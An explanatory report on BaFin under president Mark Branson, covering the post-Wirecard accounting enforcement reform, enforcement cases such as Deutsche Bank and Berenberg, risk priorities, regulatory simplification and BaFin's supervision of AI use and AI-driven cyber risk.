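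BaFin also expanded its consumer protection work. It split the responsible directorate in two, added three divisions and prepared to send trained test buyers to financial firms from 2022 to check the firms' advice to customers.

In his first months, Branson mainly contributed an attitude to decisions. He said BaFin should act even when responsibilities were not completely clear, because missing some information was a smaller risk than acting too late or not at all. But BaFin had acted quickly on incomplete information when it banned short selling in the Wirecard case. Acting quickly would have helped only if BaFin had also taken the critics seriously.

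### The president, the board and the ministry

Branson has more power than Hufeld had. The executive board had to agree on the budget together until new rules took effect on 1 July 2021, a month before Branson started. The president now draws it up alone (Compliance, *Kurswechsel bei der BaFin*, 2021). The coordinating office for the focus units and task force, the Data Intelligence Unit and a unit for BaFin's further development all report to him. BaFin's statutes (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Satzung der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht*) also allow the president to set the authority's strategy, give instructions in individual cases and take over a case. The directors still run their own departments, and the board remains responsible for BaFin.

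Branson had told the committee that the law should not fix the number of directors or departments, because business models change too fast. By January 2024 he had six directors, according to BaFin's *The executive*. They covered banks, insurance, securities, internal administration, strategy and policy, and a combined field of money laundering and the winding-up of failed banks. In May 2026 BaFin announced that from July a new financial crime division would combine money-laundering prevention with the pursuit of unlicensed firms. Unlike the 2021 reorganisation, this one took place entirely under Branson. A&O Shearman's *Bafin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision* (2026) puts the extra posts for money-laundering supervision at about 30.

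The ministry has kept a good deal of control. It must approve the organisational structure, and it chooses the vice-president from the president's proposal. In May 2022 it agreed to new principles of the kind Branson had asked for, under which BaFin informs it only of critical cases, such as those involving a large company or the stability of the markets. But under the statutes, the board still manages BaFin subject to the ministry's right to give instructions. The Leibniz Institute's demand therefore remains unmet, and a future minister could use that right more freely than the principles suggest.

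The industry also has a say through the administrative council, which oversees BaFin's management and approves its budget. The associations of banks, insurers and investment funds may each propose some of its members. Managers of supervised firms should not sit on the council, and members may not vote on matters that directly affect a company to which they have ties. These rules are looser than those for FINMA's board. Branson suggested in 2021 that the council and the budget could be the next step after FISG.

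### One set of accounts, before and after FISG

The change in accounting enforcement is the reform's most direct response to Wirecard. Suppose a listed company reports €500 million in a foreign bank account, and a newspaper claims the account is empty.

Under the old procedure, BaFin would ask FREP to examine a company's accounts, and the company could choose whether to cooperate. A company that had made an honest mistake would usually agree, and a fraudulent one had good reason to agree too, because a refusal would bring in BaFin, which had stronger powers. If the company then sent a forged bank statement, FREP could not search its offices or force the bank to confirm the balance.

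BaFin may take over if the company refuses to cooperate or rejects the panel's findings, or if BaFin has substantial doubts about the panel's work. These conditions are hard to prove while the company is still answering questions, so the case can stay for months with the panel, which has weaker powers. During that time, BaFin and the panel can each believe that the other is responsible for the next step, and investors keep buying the shares.

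Since January 2022 BaFin has been responsible for examinations of company accounts from the start, both for routine checks and for cases of suspicion. It can demand answers, inspect the company on site and use forensic investigators, and FISG added powers of search and seizure. BaFin can also tell the market that it is examining the accounts for a particular reason. If it establishes that the €500 million is missing while the rest of the examination is still under way, it can publish that finding at once.

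Branson supported the single stage at the hearing but said that he had no experience in the field. He called unclear responsibility "poison" for supervision and hoped that BaFin would keep the panel's expertise, since the fault lay in the process and not with the people. BaFin planned to take on FREP's experts at the beginning of 2022 and to have about 60 employees in the new directorate.

Under the new procedure, announcing an examination can depress the share price of a company whose accounts turn out to be correct. The procedure also depends on BaFin's willingness to doubt the company, which search powers cannot ensure. In 2019 BaFin's officials had reason to look into Wirecard, but they found the company more believable than its critics.

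BaFin's total staff grew by about a tenth, from just over 2,700 at the time of the hearing to 2,996 at the end of 2024. In a 2026 interview with St. Gallen Business Review, *Mark Branson, President of Bafin, on Financial Stability in Turbulent Times*, Branson said that accounting enforcement had many more staff, examinations and findings than before, and that some findings were fairly technical while others were very important to investors. He gave no numbers in the interview. A higher count of errors could come from better examiners or simply from more examinations.

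Early praise for the reform is even weaker evidence. Jörg Kukies, the state secretary who presented it with Branson in October 2021, mentioned that the project team had won a prize for the best agile transformation project. A consultancy and a technology company hosted the competition, and the prize was for how the team had run the project. BaFin had not yet examined any accounts under the new procedure. Branson himself says that a supervisor can rarely know what it has prevented, that BaFin still needs to grant licences and approvals faster, and that accounting enforcement cannot stop criminals at the source. He wants BaFin to use it to find the serious cases as soon as suspicions mount.

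## How BaFin intervenes and what it gives priority

At BaFin, Branson has two tools he lacked at FINMA. BaFin can fine firms, and it normally publishes the measures it takes against them, naming the firm. In his interview with St. Gallen Business Review, Branson said he wants BaFin to step in early and publicly so that other firms learn from the case.

### The measures and what triggers them

BaFin's measures range from orders that barely disturb a firm's business to the replacement of its entire management. The main ones, roughly from mild to severe, are:

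- An order to correct a defect, often after an audit. In August 2026 BaFin ordered the state-owned bank NordLB to overhaul its money-laundering controls, according to CeFPro Connect's *BaFin Tightens AML Grip on German State Banks* (2026). BaFin can also demand extra capital. It did so at Tradegate, a Berlin securities firm, after a special audit in 2025 found shortcomings in its organisation, as FX News Group's *German regulator imposes additional capital requirements on Tradegate AG* reported.
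- A fine for a past breach. Many are small. The private bank Donner & Reuschel had to pay €110,000 because it had not regularly reviewed a financial product it was offering (BaFin's *Announcement regarding Donner & Reuschel Aktiengesellschaft* (2025)).
- A limit on growth, if a firm's controls have not kept up with its business. In 2021 BaFin restricted the Berlin online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month because of weak money-laundering controls. It has since lifted the limit, as Legal 500 notes in an entry on the bank's lawyers. In March 2025 it stopped all new business at Ethena, a stablecoin provider in Frankfurt, which Branson described as a long way from meeting the requirements.
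- A special commissioner who monitors the firm from inside, if the problems are widespread.
- A special commissioner who runs the firm. The Banking Act allows this if there is evidence that the managers are unreliable or unqualified. The managers' own powers are then suspended.

BaFin took the fourth of these steps at Deutsche Finance, a Munich asset manager. It had taken measures against the group's investment company by June 2026, when two law firms began to organise the investors (*Mattil Rechtsanwälte und Dr. Greger & Collegen gründen Interessengemeinschaft für Anleger* (2026)). By September a special commissioner was in place at the firm. Deutsche Finance played down the dispute as a difference of opinion, but Schöler (2026) rejects that description in *Deutsche Finance spielt BaFin-Ermittlung runter*.

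BaFin can also restrict a practice across the whole market. Since 16 June 2026, for example, firms may sell turbo certificates to retail investors only under strict conditions (PayTechLaw, *Turbo Certificates on a Leash*, 2026). These certificates are leveraged bets on the price of something else, such as a share, and they end early if that price crosses a set threshold. BaFin can act against advertising too. In April 2026 a large European bank promoted its takeover offer for a German bank in three social media posts, and BaFin responded with an order that Huertas and Atanasova call a landmark (*Mind your messaging*, 2026).

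### The case for publicity and the objections to it

Branson defends publishing BaFin's measures mainly as a form of prevention. BaFin can never inspect everything, but a published measure shows the whole industry what it expects and will not tolerate. A published order will also be harder for a bank to put off than the letters FINMA used to send Credit Suisse, because the bank's investors and customers will have read it.

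Publication, however, can damage a firm before a court has looked at the case, and winning an appeal later may not bring the customers back. Hengeler's *Higher Administrative Court of Hesse backs BaFin's publication practice* explains that firms therefore increasingly consider challenging the publication as well as the order. In the case it describes, the court sided with BaFin, holding that the Banking Act generally requires BaFin to name the firm, with exceptions that mostly protect individual managing directors.

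BaFin does not always win in court. In May 2020, before Branson's time, the Frankfurt Administrative Court ordered it to take down an unlawful warning about a crypto company (LHR's *Frankfurt Administrative Court*). The law firm ADVANT Beiten argues in *Successfully reducing BaFin fines through appeal* that BaFin sometimes interprets the rules too broadly, and advises firms to try to get such fines cancelled entirely. ADVANT Beiten has an interest in appeals, but its complaint could become more common if Branson gets the broader, less detailed rules he wants, because they leave more to interpretation.

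Firms waiting for BaFin's permission have the opposite complaint, that it acts too slowly. Branson conceded this and said that getting faster means concentrating on the essential risks. He also defended some of the delay, saying that a new kind of business may carry risks BaFin has not seen before and that young companies have to learn what it means to be regulated. He gave no figures for how long applicants wait, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay these reasons explain.

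### Deutsche Bank and the Postbank migration

Postbank is a retail bank within the Deutsche Bank group. In a programme called Unity, Deutsche Bank moved the data of Postbank's roughly 12 million customers onto a shared IT platform, finishing in July 2023. Complaints came in faster than the bank could deal with them. BaFin publicly criticised the disruption in September. Around the start of October, it appointed a special commissioner to monitor how Deutsche Bank cleared the backlog, while leaving the bank's management in charge.

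The punishment came three years later. On 11 November 2026 BaFin fined Deutsche Bank €8 million, and it published the decision the next day. LeapRate's *Deutsche Bank Fined €8m by BaFin* (2026) sets out the two parts:

- €5.5 million was for slow complaint handling. The Securities Trading Act requires firms to have proper arrangements for complaints, and in 2023 the bank had none that could cope promptly with the extra volume.
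- €2.5 million was for delays in transferring securities accounts. BaFin treats a transfer as a customer order, which the bank must carry out without delay and within three weeks at the latest.

The case supports Branson's preference for stepping in early. The special commissioner arrived within about three months of the last transfer of data, while customers could still benefit. The fine came too late to help them, and €8 million is a small sum for a bank that earns billions a year. It probably serves mainly to warn other banks planning a migration that they must prepare for the complaints as well as for the technology.

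### Berenberg's new management

Berenberg, founded in Hamburg in 1590, is Germany's oldest private bank. It has about 1,600 employees and manages €39.4 billion for clients. Until June 2026, Hendrik Riehmer, David Mortlock and Christian Kühn ran it as partners, which also made them liable for the bank with their own money.

The audit of the 2025 accounts revealed that the bank had booked and valued some share transactions for its own account in ways that broke accounting law. The audit committee of its administrative board, the body that oversees the managers, then hired an outside firm for a forensic investigation. According to the findings, which Berenberg (2026) summarised in July, many of the transactions had been designed mainly to influence the bank's capital figures, and in individual cases to create profits, smooth them or book them early. In 2025 the managers had also approved loans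 to members of the management on terms that were not clearly in line with the market.

Such transactions matter to a supervisor even if no client loses money. If a bank values its shares too highly or books next year's gain this year, its capital looks larger than it is, and supervisors may let it take risks that its actual capital can't cover.

On 19 June 2026 BaFin suspended the powers of all three managers of Berenberg and appointed two special commissioners to run the bank: Hans-Walter Peters, its former chief executive, and Michael Horf, a former board member of Degussa Bank. Berenberg (2026) said that day that a lack of transparency had hampered the investigation. BaFin confirmed the order when the news agency dpa asked, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Berenberg-Bank*.

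BaFin replaced the bank's managers because of their behaviour, although the bank was solvent and profitable. The auditor Deloitte approved the corrected accounts without reservation on 20 July. They showed a profit of €20.2 million for 2025, down from €81.6 million the year before. The bank blamed the fall mainly on other things, including provisions for a single exposure, a restructuring and spending on IT. Its capital was 13.9% of risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the requirement, and it made about €40 million in the first half of 2026.

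Riehmer rejected all the allegations through his lawyer, and by late July the three managers were reportedly trying to regain control of the bank (Stein, 2026, *Beben bei Berenberg*). In August the Döhle group took over most of Riehmer's stake (Daum, 2026, *Neuer Gesellschafter für Berenberg*), which must have weakened his position as an owner.

Walsroder Zeitung's *Berenberg Bank* (2026) described a wider conflict in the case, since civil servants on fixed pay scales were deciding the careers of bankers with bonuses in the millions. The newspaper asked how closely BaFin wants to control the heads of banks, how many mistakes it will tolerate and what part personal connections play. The last question is awkward for BaFin because of Peters. He knows the bank well, which helps in an emergency, but the failure he is now repairing happened while he chaired its administrative board. Berenberg's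 annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, lists that post as suspended while he is special commissioner. The board's own audit committee, however, ordered the investigation.

The Berenberg case also shows the limits of Branson's transparency. BaFin did not comment on the details, so the public account of what the managers did comes mainly from a bank run by BaFin's own appointees. As far as that account shows, the case began with the annual audit, not a BaFin inspection. BaFin acted firmly once it had the evidence, but it still depended on auditors to find it.

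### Ten objectives and nine risks

BaFin has set ten strategic objectives for 2026 to 2029. Branson (2025), in *Ambitious and transparent*, explained that even 6,000 employees, twice the present number, could not oversee everything in the financial market, so BaFin uses the objectives to decide where staff and money go. Most build on its earlier medium-term targets and take account of developments such as digitalisation, the climate crisis and an ageing population. BaFin has added a separate objective for cutting bureaucracy and increasing proportionality, the principle that small, simple firms should face simpler rules. It also publishes how it defines success, so critics can check its results against that definition. But Branson called all ten objectives equally important, so they offer little help when two of them compete for the same staff.

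BaFin's annual risk report is more specific. The 2026 edition, which Branson presented on 28 January, names six risks to the financial market, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026):

- a sharp fall in international markets, where trade conflicts, government debt and high technology valuations have made prices fragile
- defaults on corporate loans, as German insolvencies and bad loans rise
- commercial property, where there are still few buyers
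- serious cyber incidents
- the dependence of many financial firms on a few IT providers, most of them outside Germany
- weak defences against money laundering, with crypto transactions a growing concern

For the first time, BaFin also listed three risks to consumers: debt from "buy now, pay later" offers, crypto investments promoted on social media, and overpriced endowment insurance, which combines life cover with saving.

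BaFin saw "no reason for alarmism", as quoted in SAFE's *BaFin risk report* (2026), because most banks and insurers were profitable and well capitalised. Branson was concerned that markets were too optimistic about risks that were hard to price. If many investors change their minds at once, prices can fall quickly enough to cause trouble elsewhere in the financial system. He also worried that a long period of economic stagnation would slowly reduce loan quality, but he did not think this would threaten the stability of the banks unless there was a very deep recession.

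### Private credit

Private credit is lending to companies by funds and other investors outside the banking system. BaFin does not supervise many of these lenders, particularly foreign ones, but German banks lend to them and German insurers invest in them. Suppose a foreign fund borrows from one German bank and two foreign banks, and a German insurer invests in it. BaFin can ask the German bank and the insurer how much they could lose, but it may not learn the fund's total debt, which largely determines how safe the German bank's loan is.

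Branson thinks supervisors should work on the part of private credit they can see. He said the next credit downturn will come under essentially today's rules, so BaFin cannot wait for better ones. It checks how well banks control their lending to private credit funds, and whether insurers looking for higher returns have bought assets they do not understand well enough. The European authorities take the lead with the largest firms. By the time of the interview, some big firms had lost hundreds of millions on individual cases, which he called significant but not threatening. His approach is sensible for a national supervisor, but it protects banks and insurers only if they know enough about the funds.

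### Simpler rules without lower capital requirements

Branson distinguishes between how strict rules are and how complicated they are, using traffic rules as a comparison. A speed limit is simple and effective, but once a city is full of traffic signs, another sign adds nothing to safety and may even distract drivers. He likens capital and liquidity requirements to the speed limit and thinks they should stay at their current level, since they have helped banks through several recent shocks. He would cut unnecessary rules, especially for small banks, and cites the Swiss small-bank regime as a model.

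BaFin has started by simplifying its own rules. In November 2024 it simplified stress tests and reporting for small banks and pointed out freedoms many of them had not been using. It expected about 950 institutions to benefit, three quarters of those in Germany. Branson (2025), in *Europe's financial sector can emerge stronger from these turbulent times*, went further, announcing that BaFin would apply some European guidelines only in part. For example, it would not fully apply new guidelines on environmental and social risks to smaller banks. "We will not win the battle against climate change with reports from small banks," he said.

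There is a good case against this, and Branson's own remarks support it. In the same speech he said that a number of small banks, insurers and investment companies had recently run into difficulties because they were poorly managed and their supervisory bodies had let them take risks they did not understand. He added that a single manager can easily become too dominant in a small firm. These are among the firms that would get simpler rules. BaFin also relies on data to identify the risky ones among more than a thousand small banks, and shorter reports could give it less data.

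Another warning comes from the United States, which loosened its rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the change had made supervision less effective. But that bank was far larger than a typical German savings bank, and the American changes also relaxed capital and liquidity rules, which Branson wants to keep.

Another objection is that leaving out guidelines conflicts with Branson's wish for a more integrated single European market. If each country leaves out those it considers excessive, a bank working in several countries has more differences to deal with. He can reply that he is exempting mainly small banks, few of which work abroad.

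Despite Branson's promise not to lower capital requirements, BaFin announced in spring 2025 that it would halve an extra buffer that banks hold against mortgage loans, from 2% to 1%, because the housing market had stabilised. This released up to €2.5 billion, or about 0.4% of the banking sector's core capital. The cut does not contradict his view of the basic requirements, since supervisors are meant to raise and lower such buffers with the state of the market, but it does mean that the total capital German banks must hold can still fall.

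### Artificial intelligence

BaFin uses artificial intelligence and must also check how it is used. It considers the technology a source of cyber risk and a possible cause of a market crash.

BaFin has used machine learning in its market-abuse analysis since 2024. In 2025 Branson said the results had become more accurate and that the chances of being caught "have never been so high", according to Sims in *German financial watchdog*. He gave no error rates or numbers of cases, and such a statement is also meant to deter abuse. He expects the technology to speed up the preparation of decisions, so that supervisors have more time to make them.

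The cyber risk became more urgent in spring 2026 with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. On 12 May Branson warned that such models could find many weaknesses in old and new IT systems remarkably fast, and would exploit them ever more rapidly. He called stronger security "an urgent and essential investment" that the industry could afford. Sims reported in *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* that BaFin had announced a new division for short "IT spotlight" inspections. These take much less time than a full review of a bank's IT, so BaFin can do more of them and react to recent incidents. They will presumably miss some deeper faults, but checking more firms seems better when attackers are getting faster.

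Since July 2026 BaFin has also supervised how financial firms comply with the EU's AI Act. Branson said BaFin would make sure everyone has fair access to financial services and AI does not discriminate against anyone. A year earlier he had warned that AI could make unfair discrimination worse (BaFin's *We want to enable digital progress* (2025)).

BaFin began by checking that firms tell people when they are dealing with AI, avoid banned practices and train their staff. The rules most relevant to discrimination come later. BaFin will supervise "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or calculate health insurance surcharges, only from December 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen*. The Act requires that the people overseeing these systems can override or reverse the systems' decisions. BaFin can fine firms up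 to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover in the most serious cases.

Branson compares the boom in AI investment with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Investors then put far too much money into internet companies, many of which failed, although the internet did change how people do business. He expects something similar from AI. The money is concentrated in a chain from AI and software companies to chipmakers, data centres and energy suppliers, so a disappointment at one end could spread to the other. Much of the money is borrowed, a large part of it from private credit. He would therefore watch the quality of loans, including those made outside the banks, for early signs of trouble.
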